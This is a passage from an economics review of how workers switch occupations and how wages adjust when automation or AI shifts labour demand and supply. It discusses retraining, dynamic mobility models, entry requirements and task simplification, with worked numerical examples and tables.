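Retraining could raise the mobility gain by making hard moves easier. The case for it is strongest where lack of a particular skill keeps people out of good jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross find that clerical work for young women grew in the same cities where older telephone operators left work or took lower-paid jobs. A typing course might have helped some of those operators, unless employers preferred younger women.

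Another kind of retraining would help people return to their old occupation. Braxton and Taska suggest that policies to encourage retraining during unemployment may be worthwhile. The suggestion follows from their finding that people lose most when they lack the skills their old occupation now requires, but the finding does not show that a course can teach those skills at a reasonable cost.

Sweden has long spent heavily on helping displaced workers. Edin and colleagues cite evidence that its occupational retraining programmes raise earnings, and say the programmes may have helped keep losses small. But they also found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though those estimates are less precise, so retraining is unlikely to be the main reason.

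Fan argues against the usual retraining, which prepares people for work similar to their old jobs. When both cognitive occupations in the small economy lost 30 per cent of demand, their wages fell by 23.2 per cent and manual wages by 6.8 per cent. Retraining a market researcher as an accountant would therefore recover none of the loss. Retraining the same person as an equally capable machine operator would recover up to 16.5 points, but it would probably take much longer, and the person might be less good at the new work or like it less.

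This argument is about which jobs to train people for, and Fan does not evaluate any training programme. If workers find it very hard to move between dissimilar occupations without help, a programme that makes such moves possible could be especially valuable. But training many people for the same job could lower pay in that job, so results from a small trial may not hold for a national programme.

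In Ek's 2025 results, the generalists who left routine work kept pace without special help, so a programme that mainly enrols them would pay for moves that many would have made anyway. The specialists fall behind, but they are also the furthest from any other occupation and probably the most expensive to retrain.

For workers exposed to AI, some of the safest destinations require a licence. In Fan's ratings, AI could do only 8 per cent of a licensed practical nurse's tasks, compared with 86 per cent of an economist's. To become a nurse, an economist would need the qualification as well as the skills, so a short course would not be enough. Labour supply to licensed occupations was also less elastic in the German data. Because few people can enter a licensed occupation, its pay should fall less when workers leave other fields. The few who qualify may therefore gain more than they would elsewhere.

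Age affects both how easily people move and how long they benefit. A course that takes a year out of work and raises later pay by 10 per cent takes about ten years to pay for itself, even if tuition is free. A 35-year-old has time to recoup the lost wages, but most 60-year-olds do not. Carpena and Galle's elasticity for moves between routine and non-routine work is 5.38 for workers under 33 and 1.40 for those over 46. Since the mobility gain is proportional to the elasticity, the older group would recover about a quarter as much from the same wage gaps. The estimate for younger workers is imprecise, so the true ratio could be quite different. For workers near retirement, income support may be more useful than a course.

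## How long does reallocation take?

The elasticities so far measure changes over seven years or more. Within a single year, far fewer workers change occupation in response to pay, so a sudden shock at first mainly affects wages. With a first-year supply elasticity of 0.1 and a σ of 1.34, pass-through would be 0.93 instead of 0.30, and a 30 per cent shock would lower textile machine operators' wages by about 28 per cent. Their wages would then recover as operators left the occupation.

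### Why people leave slowly

Much of what operators know is useful only in a mill. Suppose an operator with 15 years' experience earns 20 dollars an hour, and a beginner earns 15 dollars in either the mill or a packing job. If mill pay falls by 20 per cent, the experienced operator earns 16 dollars, which is still more than the 15 dollars he would start on as a packer, so he stays. A school-leaver would earn only 12 dollars in the mill, so he takes the packing job instead.

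The occupation then shrinks mainly through retirement. If careers last 36 years, about one operator in 36 retires each year. With no newcomers, the number of operators falls from 100,000 to 72,000 in about 12 years. If half as many people join as before, the same fall takes more than 23 years.

Operators who would gain from leaving may also have to wait until they complete a course, get a licence or find a vacancy. Some may stay because they expect pay in the mill to recover once others have left.

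### Weighing this year's wage against later ones

Many dynamic models of this choice build on one by Artuç, Chaudhuri and McLaren (2008), in *Trade Shocks and Labor Adjustment*, which appeared in a journal in 2010. It concerns moves between industries, but the same equations work for occupations. Each year, a worker in industry i earns the wage there, learns how much they would like to be in each industry next, and decides whether to move. They choose the industry j with the highest value of

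ε<sub>j</sub> − τ<sub>ij</sub> + βV′<sub>j</sub>

ε<sub>j</sub> is the worker's personal liking for industry j that year, τ<sub>ij</sub> is the average cost of moving from i to j (zero for staying), and V′<sub>j</sub> is the expected value of being in j next year. The discount factor β is the weight on next year relative to this one, for example 0.97. The value of being in an industry is the year's wage plus the expected value of the best choice at the end of the year, so it includes all later wages and moves.

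The ε terms follow a Gumbel distribution, as in the German model, and ν measures their spread. If m<sub>ij</sub> is the share of workers in i who move to j, then

ln(m<sub>ij</sub>/m<sub>ii</sub>) = [β(V′<sub>j</sub> − V′<sub>i</sub>) − τ<sub>ij</sub>]/ν

Nobody can observe V′, because it depends on what workers expect of all future wages. Artuç and colleagues get round this by using next year's moves. If many people pay the cost of moving to j next year, they must expect j to do well after that. Substituting those moves for the later part of V′ gives

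ln(m<sub>ij</sub>/m<sub>ii</sub>) = (β/ν)(w′<sub>j</sub> − w′<sub>i</sub>) + β ln(m′<sub>ij</sub>/m′<sub>jj</sub>) − (1 − β)τ<sub>ij</sub>/ν + news

A prime marks next year's value, and "news" is what workers don't learn until next year. Because next year's moves account for the more distant future, the coefficient on the wage gap measures the response to a single year's pay. News could affect both next year's wages and next year's moves, so the regression uses only the variation in them that earlier wages and moves predict.

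The number of people who move each year is not enough to estimate how strongly moves respond to wages. If all n industries are alike, the share of workers who move to any one of the others is 1/(e<sup>τ/ν</sup> + n − 1), which depends on τ and ν only through their ratio. Doubling both leaves the flows unchanged but halves their response to wages. The level of the flows therefore gives τ/ν, and their response to wage gaps gives ν.

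Artuç and colleagues apply this to men in six broad American industries. With a β of 0.97, and after correcting for moves their survey misses, they find a moving cost τ of 6.6 years' average wages and a ν of 1.9. These values imply that about 13 per cent of workers change industry each year. The cost is for an average worker in an arbitrary year, and the people who move are those with unusually strong reasons of their own. Workers change industry often, in both directions at once, and mostly for reasons other than pay. *Trade Policy and Wage Inequality*, which extends the model to occupations, reports that the costs of switching occupation and industry are both high and of similar size.

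In the paper's main simulation, the government suddenly removes a tariff and the price of manufactured goods drops by 30 per cent. Real wages in manufacturing fall by 22 per cent at first but end up only 2.45 per cent below where they started. Manufacturing's share of employment falls from 25 to 16 per cent, and most of that decline happens within eight years.

### A small yearly response adds up

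Fan adapts this model to occupations by using log wages and allowing the yearly draws to be correlated across similar occupations. The US Current Population Survey is too small to track moves between 306 occupations, so Fan sorts them into 15 groups with similar skill requirements and uses the survey to measure yearly moves between the groups from 1976 to 2019.

The resulting short-run elasticity is 0.07 (standard error 0.018). If pay in another group is 1 per cent higher for one year, the number of people who move there rises by 0.07 per cent relative to the number who stay. The comparable figure from Artuç and colleagues is about 0.5 to 0.7. Fan attributes the gap mainly to the correction for similarity, which removes the easy moves between similar occupations, and partly to the grouping, which hides moves within each group. Errors in the data could also contribute, because a wrongly recorded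 occupation shows up as a move that never happened and that no wage change could explain.

The earlier economy of 100,000 operators and 100,000 packers shows how such a small response can matter. Suppose that 5 per cent of each group switch to the other every year, and that operators' pay then falls by 10 per cent. If everyone knew that the cut would last only a year, the share of operators who leave would rise from 5 to 5.03 per cent. If the cut is permanent, people who leave now avoid it for years. With a β of 0.96, a permanent gap counts about seven times as much as a one-year gap, so the share rises to 5.24 per cent. The share of packers who become operators falls by the same amount.

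Together, these changes reduce the number of operators by about 490 in the first year. The reduction grows to 3,200 after ten years and eventually to 4,900, so a tenth of the response happens in the first year. The long-run elasticity of the relative number of operators is close to 1, or 14 times the figure of 0.07.

That is close to Fan's estimate of 1.10 for moves across skills, which is based on changes over decades. But the match depends on the assumed turnover. The long-run elasticity would be 1.75 if 2 per cent of workers switched each year and 0.54 if 10 per cent did.

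### Adoption over 35 years or over five

The speed of adoption determines whether the wage loss builds up or arrives at once and fades. The table shows operators' relative wage when the same 30 per cent shock arrives at different speeds. The example assumes a long-run elasticity of 3.12 and workers who do not look ahead. Each year, the number of operators moves a tenth of the way to its long-run level at that year's wage.

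| Adoption | Wage loss in year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 35 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 24% | 13% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Evenly over 5 years | 5% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Evenly over 35 years | 1% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 9% |

The final loss is the same in each row, but the path to it matters a great deal to workers. An operator who is 55 when a five-year adoption begins takes the largest cut at 60 and may retire before pay recovers. If adoption takes 35 years, the same operator retires before most of the loss occurs.

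Automation in the United States looks like the case in the last row of the table. Fan estimates that relative wages in exposed occupations fell gradually from 1985. Employment absorbed about two thirds of the relative fall in demand, and the other third reached wages. The static model also has about a third reaching wages on average, so adoption was slow enough for workers to keep up by changing occupations.

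For AI, Fan simulates a shock that reaches the same scale by 2030. Employment absorbs less than a third of the fall in demand at first, and roughly another third over the following decades. A 30 per cent shock would therefore lower the relative wage of an occupation with average pass-through by more than 20 per cent at first. The loss would later shrink to somewhat over 10 per cent.

### Why mobility seems to recover half the loss

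In the dynamic model, mobility offsets about half of the wage losses from automation, compared with a fifth in Fan's static model. The main reason is that workers in the dynamic model draw a new set of productivities each year, not that they have more time to adjust. Someone who suits the mill this year may suit packing better next year, and can then leave without losing anything. In the static model, people become operators because the work suits them better than anything else, and they give up that advantage if they leave. Fan acknowledges in a footnote that workers would lose more by moving if their productivity were permanent.

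Ordinary turnover reduces workers' expected losses from a pay cut even if nobody leaves because of it. Suppose operators' pay falls permanently by 10 per cent, and every year 5 per cent of them leave for unrelated reasons and do not return. With an annual discount factor (β) of 0.96, the present value of the loss is 25 times the annual pay cut for someone who never leaves, compared with an expected 11.4 times for someone with a 5 per cent chance of leaving each year. Turnover therefore reduces the expected loss by 55 per cent.

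The same mechanism explains why manufacturing workers in the tariff simulation of Artuç and colleagues gain 1.7 per cent over their lifetimes, although their industry's wages never fully recover. Cheaper goods raise real wages in the other industries, and most manufacturing workers can expect to work in one of them eventually.

Some people change occupation repeatedly and others hardly ever do. The specialists in Ek's Swedish data mostly stayed in routine work and bore the loss year after year, so a recovery of one half is far too high a figure for them. The corresponding figure for AI, a recovery of about a third of the loss during the transition, is also too high for workers who rarely switch.

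### What causes the delay?

Economists agree that reallocation is slow but disagree about why. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, argue that its speed depends on how much the skills a technology favours differ from those people already have. They compare two American episodes in which technology raised demand for some occupations: manufacturing innovations such as electricity and the assembly line after 1900, and information technology after 1980.

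After 1900, men moved quickly into the occupations most common in manufacturing, and the manufacturing wage premium hardly rose. After 1980, relative wages in occupations that relied on information technology rose within a decade, but relative employment in them grew only after 2000. Men under 30 accounted for almost all of that growth. Their response was 124 per cent larger than older men's, compared with 21 per cent after 1900. The occupations favoured after 1980 also had tasks less like those in the rest of the economy.

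The timing counts against the explanation that information technology simply spread slowly, because wages and employment would then both have risen slowly. Instead, wages rose long before employment did. General obstacles to moving are also an unlikely explanation, because many were probably worse in 1900, when factory work often meant leaving the countryside. But two episodes are a small sample, and the early wage evidence covers manufacturing as a whole because the census did not record incomes before 1940. Adão and colleagues also had to assume that the ranking of occupations by task content was similar in 1900 and 1980, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that skills explain the whole difference.

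In their model, reallocation is slow because it depends on younger workers replacing older ones. When older workers do not switch occupations, people already working in 1980 could expect to see only half of the eventual adjustment during their careers.

*Occupations and Import Competition* (Traiberman 2019) puts more weight on the experience that workers lose when they switch. Danish records that follow the same people for years show how pay grows with time in an occupation. A model that leaves this out counts experienced workers' reluctance to start again as a cost of switching, and overstates that cost by a factor of three. In *Spotlight Research Faculty*, a summary for New York University, Traiberman puts the average cost of switching occupation at 31 per cent of income, more than half of which reflects lost experience and comparative advantage. This suggests that much of the very high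 τ in the American estimates is the value of the experience and comparative advantage that people would lose, which a subsidy for switching would not restore.

Bocquet (2024), in *The Network Origin of Slow Labor Reallocation*, attributes slow reallocation to the small number of feasible moves between occupations. The French employment agency's experts list which moves between about 500 occupations are feasible, and the average occupation has only seven. Workers are 95 per cent less likely to make a move that is not on the list. To get from one cluster of similar occupations to another, workers often have to pass through one of a few "bridge" occupations, such as logistics technician or sales assistant. If jobs in these occupations are scarce, workers cannot complete the move.

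In Bocquet's simulation of robot adoption, reallocation takes about 40 quarters, and more than 80 for a minority of occupations. The delay reduces the welfare gains from robots by about 40 per cent. In the simplest version of the model, workers can switch occupations only after losing a job, and 2.5 per cent lose theirs each quarter, so the average wait is 40 quarters. The full model lets people search while employed and gives a similar figure. The result comes from a calibrated model rather than from observing workers adjust to robots.

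*The structure of occupational mobility in France* describes a different kind of bottleneck, an occupation that people enter from many others but leave for only a few. Adding jobs in such an occupation would speed up moves into it but might slow later moves out.

Reallocation can also be slow because employers adopt the technology at different times. *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum 2021) finds that Danish manufacturers typically buy their robots in a single year, at an average cost of about 600,000 dollars, and that large firms tend to go first. Adoption therefore spreads over decades, slowly at first and then faster. In Humlum's model, robots lowered production workers' real wages by 5.4 per cent, and the loss would have been eight times as large if workers had not switched occupations. Younger workers could move into technical jobs, so older production workers bore most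 of the lifetime losses.

An eighth is much smaller than the shares of 0.30 to 0.50 in Fan's and the German estimates. Humlum finds that firms cannot easily replace one kind of worker with another, so σ is low. A low σ lowers pass-through, which may explain part of the difference.

| Study | Simulated shock | Main cause of delay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artuç and colleagues | Sudden end of a US tariff | Cost of moving, personal tastes | Mostly within 8 years |
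| Traiberman | 10% change in Danish import prices | Lost experience | About 10 years |
| Bocquet | Robots in France | Few routes, scarce openings | About 10 years, over 20 for some |
| Adão and colleagues | US information technology | Specific skills, turnover of generations | Several decades |

Unemployment can help tell these causes apart. If only moving costs or lost experience hold people back, they keep working in their old occupation at lower pay. If openings are scarce, some also spend time out of work. *A Survey of Empirical Models of Labor Transitions Following Trade Liberalization* similarly divides the research on trade into models of moving costs and models of job search. The unemployment among Swedes who started in declining occupations suggests that openings matter. Fan, like Artuç and colleagues, leaves out unemployment by assuming that everybody works.

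Different causes of slow reallocation also suggest different policies. In Bocquet's simulations, subsidising jobs in bridge occupations shortens reallocation by three times as much as subsidising jobs in the expanding occupations. That result would not apply to workers who stay mainly because they have 20 years of experience in their occupation.

How long reallocation takes may also depend on whether an occupation is growing or shrinking. The occupations that relied on information technology could expand only by finding people with the right skills, whereas a shrinking occupation needs only to stop replacing workers who leave. This may be why employment kept pace with American automation but lagged far behind demand for information technology skills over the same decades.

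### Is AI by 2030 too severe a test?

In Fan's scenario, a shock that took automation more than three decades happens in about five years. Agrawal, Kim and Tambe (2026), in *From Mainframes to Machine Learning*, write that digital technologies still spread slowly and unevenly between firms, and that the gap between the skills firms need and those workers have changes as the technologies spread. If AI follows that pattern, wages would fall more gradually than in the simulation. But unlike robots, software does not need a 600,000-dollar installation, so the history of robots may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

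The estimated response of 0.07 may also be too low. Errors in the survey push it down, and it would understate the response to a large, well-publicised change if workers react more to such a change than to the ordinary yearly movements in pay used for the estimate. The model also leaves out the arrival of new generations of workers. Students who see pay collapse in an occupation they have not yet invested in can choose another, which speeds up adjustment without any experienced worker having to move.

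Other assumptions make the scenario too mild. Nobody becomes unemployed, and nobody loses the value of long experience, because the simulation redraws each worker's productivity every year. The simulated workers also know the whole future path of wages after the initial surprise, whereas real workers have to guess which occupations AI will affect next and may put off expensive retraining until they know.

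Fan assumes the size of the shock and that it stops growing in 2030. If AI went on to take over tasks in the occupations that displaced workers had moved to, some of them would have to move again, and the recovery in wages after 2030 might not happen.

Adão and colleagues end by asking whether AI will resemble manufacturing after 1900 or information technology after 1980. If demand shifts towards the manual and interpersonal work that Fan rates as least exposed, experienced office workers will find few new jobs similar to the work they already do, just as older workers did after 1980.

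## What if the technology changes what a job requires?

If AI made unfamiliar work easier to learn, displaced office workers could move into more occupations, but other people could also learn office work more easily. The models so far assume that a technology changes what employers would pay for an occupation's work, but not who can do it. Without that assumption, the effect on wages or on employment can reverse.

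### When supply shifts as well as demand

Suppose a new control system finds faults in textile machines and guides the repair, so that people can learn in a week what used to take a year. At 20 dollars an hour, more people are now willing and able to be operators, which means the supply shock s is positive. As before, the wage changes by (σΔd − s)/(σ + θ) per cent and employment by σ(θΔd + s)/(σ + θ) per cent, where Δd is the demand shock.

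With σ = 1.34, θ = 3.12 and no change in demand, an s of 20 per cent lowers the wage by 4.5 per cent and raises the number of operators by 6.0 per cent. If machines instead take over the loading and cleaning and leave only the difficult repairs, some operators will not be good enough at repairs to be worth hiring. If this makes s minus 20 per cent, the wage rises by 4.5 per cent and the number of operators falls by 6.0 per cent.

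Most technologies shift demand too. The table combines a 10 per cent fall in demand with different changes in supply.

| Supply shock, s | Change in wage | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | +1.5% | −15.4% |
| 0 | −3.0% | −9.4% |
| +20% | −7.5% | −3.4% |
| +40% | −12.0% | +2.6% |

The wage rises despite weaker demand if supply falls by more than σ times the demand shock, here 13.4 per cent. Employment rises if supply grows by more than θ times the demand shock, here 31.2 per cent. If newly qualified people increase supply by less than that, the wage falls further and employment falls less than if supply had not changed.

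### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the outcome depends on whether automation removes an occupation's expert tasks, which take the most training, or its inexpert ones. They compare two American clerical occupations that lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and kept solving problems and making decisions. Inventory clerks lost work that included checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

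| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Real wages overall rose by about a quarter over this period, so accounting clerks gained about a tenth relative to other workers and inventory clerks lost about three tenths. These two occupations are weak evidence, since the growth of warehousing probably raised demand for inventory clerks as well.

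In their model, Autor and Thompson assume that anyone who can do a task can also do every easier one, and that each worker must do all the tasks in the occupation that machines do not. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter. When machines take over the last expert task, anyone can do the job, so employment jumps and the wage drops to what unskilled work pays. If they take over only easier tasks, workers become more productive and their wage rises.

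In this model, however, losing easy tasks does not disqualify anybody, because everyone in the occupation could already do the hardest task. Employment in the occupation stays constant and falls only relative to occupations that have just opened up. The number of qualified people can shrink only if qualifying also depends on the average difficulty of the work. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), a less technical essay, describes less expert workers dropping out when the job requires more time on difficult tasks. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) reports a possible example, a 14 to 15 per cent fall in vacancies for junior software developers relative to senior ones after the release of ChatGPT.

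Autor and Thompson test the argument on 303 occupations. To avoid relying on their own judgement of each job, they measure expertise by the rarity of the words in official task descriptions. A word counts as expert if it is uncommon and appears mostly in one field, as "elasticity" does. "Pernicious" doesn't count because, although uncommon, it appears in many fields. They then compare descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation lost and gained. The table shows how these changes are related to wages and employment over a decade, comparing occupations within the same broad group.

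| Change in the occupation | Wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

Higher wages go with both more tasks and more expertise in a job. Employment is also higher when a job has more tasks, as after a rise in demand for workers, but lower when it requires more expertise, as after a fall in their supply.

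If these were pure shifts in demand and supply, the ratios would give elasticities of about 2.9 for σ (first row) and 4.3 for θ (second row). Both are somewhat above Fan's values of 1.34 and 3.12, but well within the margins of error. The shifts are unlikely to be pure, though, because a machine that removes easy tasks also makes workers more productive, which affects demand. MIT (2026) lecture slides on the same argument, which take this effect into account, predict that a job that loses a quarter of its tasks, all of them expert, will have higher employment but a lower or unchanged wage.

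Autor and Thompson mention another explanation for falling employment, which is that firms needed fewer accounting clerks once each could do more. Such a fall in demand should have lowered the wage, but average pay could still have risen if the lowest-paid clerks left first. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who does a job from changes in what it pays the same person, but their estimates were too imprecise.

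Occupations also gain and lose tasks for reasons unrelated to technology. Autor and Thompson therefore calculate how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks from 1977. Wages grew faster in occupations with a predicted rise in expertise than in those with a predicted fall.

The employment result is weaker. Across 300 occupations, predicted expertise has no detectable relation to employment (−0.016, standard error 0.040). A strong negative relation (−0.163, standard error 0.041) appears only when Autor and Thompson leave out four occupations where employment collapsed, including telephone operators and a group of textile machine operators. They argue that the model assumes some work always remains for people, and in these occupations little did. That is a fair description of telephone operators, but dropping occupations because their employment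 fell so much can bias an estimate of what makes employment fall. The simpler comparison in the table does not depend on leaving them out.

### How many more people could do each job with AI?

In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) apply the same idea to AI. They had the language model GPT-5.2 rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 American occupations, once for a person working alone and once for a person with an AI assistant. They convert the ratings into months of training, from about a week to five years, and drop tasks that AI could do almost entirely by itself. They take the average for the remaining tasks as the occupation's new entry requirement.

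The share of tasks that need high expertise, the second-highest of five levels, falls from 30 per cent without AI to 8 per cent with an AI assistant. Hosseini and Lichtinger then count how many workers meet each new requirement, assuming that workers have the expertise their present occupation requires. For the average occupation, the share of the workforce that qualifies rises by 11 percentage points. Measuring workers' expertise by their education instead hardly changes the wage results.

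Most people who qualify for a job will not take it. If an occupation employs 1 per cent of the workforce, another 11 per cent of the workforce become qualified for it, and one in 50 of those would choose it at the present wage, then the potential entrants equal 22 per cent of the occupation's current employment, so s is 22 per cent.

The ratings show why exposure to AI alone is a poor guide to changes in the supply of qualified workers. AI could automate about 30 per cent of the tasks of both university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. For teaching assistants, these include expert tasks such as grading, so automating them raises the share of the workforce that qualifies by almost 30 percentage points. For aerospace engineers, they are mostly documentation and record keeping, so the remaining work is harder on average. Few people are close to having the training to be aerospace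 engineers anyway, so the number who qualify hardly changes.

Hosseini and Lichtinger put these supply shifts into a model of wages, together with estimates of how much time AI saves in each occupation.

| Effects of AI included | Variance of log wages across occupations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.201 |
| Lower entry requirements | 0.187 |
| Higher productivity | 0.253 |
| Both | 0.230 |

Lower job requirements reduce inequality because they bring more competition into well-paid occupations, except at the very top, where few people are close to qualifying. Productivity gains raise inequality because AI saves the most time in highly paid work. In this simulation, the productivity gains have the larger effect, so inequality rises overall.

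That outcome depends heavily on σ, which Hosseini and Lichtinger set at 5. In their model, a productivity gain of g per cent raises what employers would pay by only (1 − 1/σ)g per cent, because extra output lowers its price. If we use this as Δd in the wage equation, the wage rises only if (σ − 1)g is larger than s, the growth in supply. With g at 17 per cent, the average time saving, supply would have to grow by 68 per cent to cancel the wage gain if σ is 5, but by only 6 per cent if σ is 1.34. With the lower σ, entry requirements would matter far more, and the combined effect might well reduce inequality.

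They also leave out the possibility that firms use AI to replace workers in some tasks, not only to make them faster. When they add this possibility in an appendix, inequality can rise or fall considerably, depending on assumptions that are hard to check.

A second version of their model replaces the single scale of expertise with retraining times between 94 groups of occupations, again estimated by a language model. AI shortens the average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89. In the long run, this alone lowers the variance of log wages by about 9 per cent, and four fifths of the fall happens within nine years. In the model, the number of lawyers, judges and related workers more than doubles, and their pay falls by about 17 per cent. This is hard to believe, because the model assumes that every cost of entering an occupation, including the cost of getting a licence, shrinks in proportion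 to retraining time. AI may help people learn law faster, but they will still need to earn a law degree and pass the bar exam unless the rules change.

### Simpler tasks and slower learning

A tool can also help people in jobs they already have. In experiments, AI has often raised the output of less skilled workers more than that of skilled workers. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification, meaning the technology lowers the skill a task requires. They distinguish it from automation, where a machine does the task, and from augmentation, where every worker does it faster by the same percentage.

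In Althoff and Reichardt's model, each worker has five kinds of skill. Workers are most productive where their skills match the tasks, and they learn by doing tasks beyond their present skills. The researchers estimate the model from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979, when they were young, then use language models' ratings of tasks to simulate the effects of AI.

In the middle scenario for AI progress, the ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24 per cent, and average wages rise by 28 per cent. Simplification accounts for most of the fall in inequality, while automation and augmentation account for most of the wage growth. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative wages fall the most, as expected when labour supply shifts. Simplification also reduces wage growth, because people learn less from easier tasks and average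 skill falls over time.

These figures assume that everybody uses AI, but less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt add adoption costs that match current use, the wage ratio falls by 15 per cent instead of 24, and average wages rise by only 0.3 per cent instead of 28. The fall in inequality therefore depends much less on everybody using AI than the rise in average wages does.

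The figures come from the June 2026 version of the paper. In the November 2025 version, Althoff and Reichardt (2025) reported a 24 per cent rise in average wages, with gains of more than 40 per cent in the bottom half of the distribution and almost none at the top. They also found that only mathematical skill became more valuable. In the newer version, mathematical and manual skill keep much of their value, and verbal skill loses the most. The main result, that simplification reduces inequality, is the same in both.

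Hosseini and Lichtinger reach the opposite conclusion from Althoff and Reichardt about inequality overall, although both papers find that making tasks easier reduces it. One reason is that the time savings in Hosseini and Lichtinger's paper go mainly to highly paid occupations, whereas Althoff and Reichardt's productivity gains are spread fairly evenly. Hosseini and Lichtinger also measure inequality only between occupations, so they miss any narrowing of pay gaps among people who do the same job. Both papers rely on language models to judge how much easier AI makes a task, and nobody can yet check most of those judgements against experience.

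### What workers do with the time they save

When a machine takes over one task, people already in the job can spend more time on the others. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, firms divide the freed time among the remaining tasks in proportion to the time each already took. Suppose an accountant spends 40 per cent of her time entering data, 30 per cent on analysis and 30 per cent with clients. If software takes over the data entry, she spends half her time on analysis and half with clients, and gets two thirds more of each done.

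Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Technology and Labor Markets* that a technology's effect on demand for an occupation depends on how exposed the occupation's tasks are on average and on whether that exposure is concentrated in a few of them. Automatic telephone switching could do nearly everything an operator did, so operators had almost no other tasks to shift to. Software that files expense reports for economists gives them more time for economics.

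Their equations show why concentration matters. Let c be the cost of getting a task done, η the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour within a task, and λ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With wages and other influences on the occupation constant, the labour that employers want for a task is proportional to

c<sup>η − λ</sup>

Liu and colleagues assume that η is larger than λ, so cheaper machines reduce the labour used on a task. Suppose that η − λ is 2 and that an occupation has four tasks that take equal time. If better machines lower the cost of every task by 20 per cent, labour demand falls to 0.8², or 64 per cent of its old level. If the same total improvement, measured in logarithms, happens in only one task, the cost of that task falls to 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent of its old level, and demand for labour on it falls to 17 per cent. The other three tasks need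 as much labour as before, so the occupation's total labour demand falls to 79 per cent.

Employers therefore want 36 per cent fewer workers in the first case and 21 per cent fewer in the second. Dividing these figures by σ + θ, which is 4.46, gives wage falls of about 8 and 5 per cent. The concentrated improvement lowers wages less because most of it comes after people have largely stopped doing the task.

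To test this, Liu and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of what American workers did in each decade since 1850. Employment grew more slowly in occupations whose tasks were, on average, more exposed to new technology. Among occupations with the same average exposure, employment grew faster where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. The pattern holds in most periods, but not between 1880 and 1920, when changes in the census definitions of occupations make the data unreliable. The benefit of concentration was largest for the youngest workers already in the occupation, who may find it easier to switch to other tasks.

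Liu and colleagues treat these changes in employment as changes in demand, but employment alone cannot show whether demand or supply changed. When a machine takes over a few easy tasks, their account and Autor and Thompson's both imply higher wages, but Liu and colleagues would expect employment to do relatively well, while Autor and Thompson would expect it to fall.

The change in tasks also affects workers in the same occupation differently. Freund and Mann's 2025 paper *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* studies this effect. As Hosseini and Lichtinger describe it, automation changes how important each task is to the job, so its effect on a worker's wage depends on how productive that worker is at the remaining tasks.

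For example, suppose market researchers spend half their time analysing data and half interviewing clients. Some produce 24 dollars an hour on data and 16 on interviews, while the others produce 16 on data and 24 on interviews, so everyone earns 20 dollars an hour. Then AI takes over the data analysis. If the value of interviews does not change, the data specialists now earn 16 dollars and the interview specialists 24. If the two groups are the same size, average pay is still 20 dollars, and a study of occupational wages would show no effect. But the data specialists have lost a fifth of their pay, so they have the most reason to leave, even if many other occupations need interviewers.

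### More workers at the same wage, or a stronger response to pay

Lower job requirements can also change the supply elasticity, θ. The shift s lowers pay even if demand stays the same, whereas a higher θ has no effect until something else changes the wage. The table shows both effects for the textile operators' original 30 per cent fall in demand.

| Change in supply | Fall in operators' wage |
|---|---|
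| None | 9.0% |
| 20% more people want the job at the old wage | 13.5% |
| θ doubles to 6.24 | 5.3% |
| Both | 7.9% |

There are good reasons to expect θ to rise. In the Roy model, θ is high when people differ little in productivity, so a tool that helps the least skilled most would raise it by narrowing those differences. In the German model of Böhm and colleagues, supply elasticity depends on how many people already move between occupations. If easier retraining raised the share who switch between two equally large occupations from 2 to 3 per cent, the supply elasticity of each would rise by about half. A technology that removes easy tasks could have the opposite effect, because fewer outsiders would be able to enter the occupation.

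The evidence so far can detect shifts in supply but not changes in θ. A study of one period has two numbers for each occupation, the change in its wage and the change in its employment. If we know σ and θ, and wages elsewhere stay the same, these numbers give the two shocks:

Δd = Δ ln w + (1/σ) Δ ln L

s = Δ ln L − θ Δ ln w

That leaves nothing from which to estimate a change in θ. To measure one, economists would have to compare how workers respond to similar demand shocks before and after the technology arrives, which Autor and Thompson's regressions do not do. The simulations of AI can include both effects, but only because the models assume how requirements affect people's choices. Böhm and colleagues found that the pattern of which German occupations have more elastic supply than others was stable between 1975 and 2010, while computers spread through offices and factories. But that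 pattern could have stayed the same even if θ had risen.

If wages and employment both fall, demand must have fallen, because the first equation makes Δd negative for any σ. Fan uses this to argue that automation lowered demand for exposed occupations. But a simultaneous supply shock would distort an estimate of θ. In the earlier example where 20 per cent more people wanted the job, the wage fell by 7.5 per cent and employment by 3.4 per cent. Someone who took this for a pure demand shock would divide 3.4 by 7.5 and estimate a θ of 0.45 instead of 3.12.

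If the wage rises and employment falls, the second equation makes s negative for any θ, so supply must have fallen, whatever happened to demand. But this inference holds only when the wage measured is the skill price. If average pay rises only because the least productive workers have left, a fall in demand looks like a fall in supply.

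## What do these models imply for AI, and what do the data show so far?

Projections for AI differ more in how AI changes employers' demand for labor than in how easily workers switch occupations. In three recent models, workers can switch occupations. In the first, pay rises slightly less in occupations exposed to AI than in others. In the second, exposed occupations decline as fast as declining occupations did in past decades. In the third, exposed occupations attract workers from the least exposed ones.

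### Language models as a small shock

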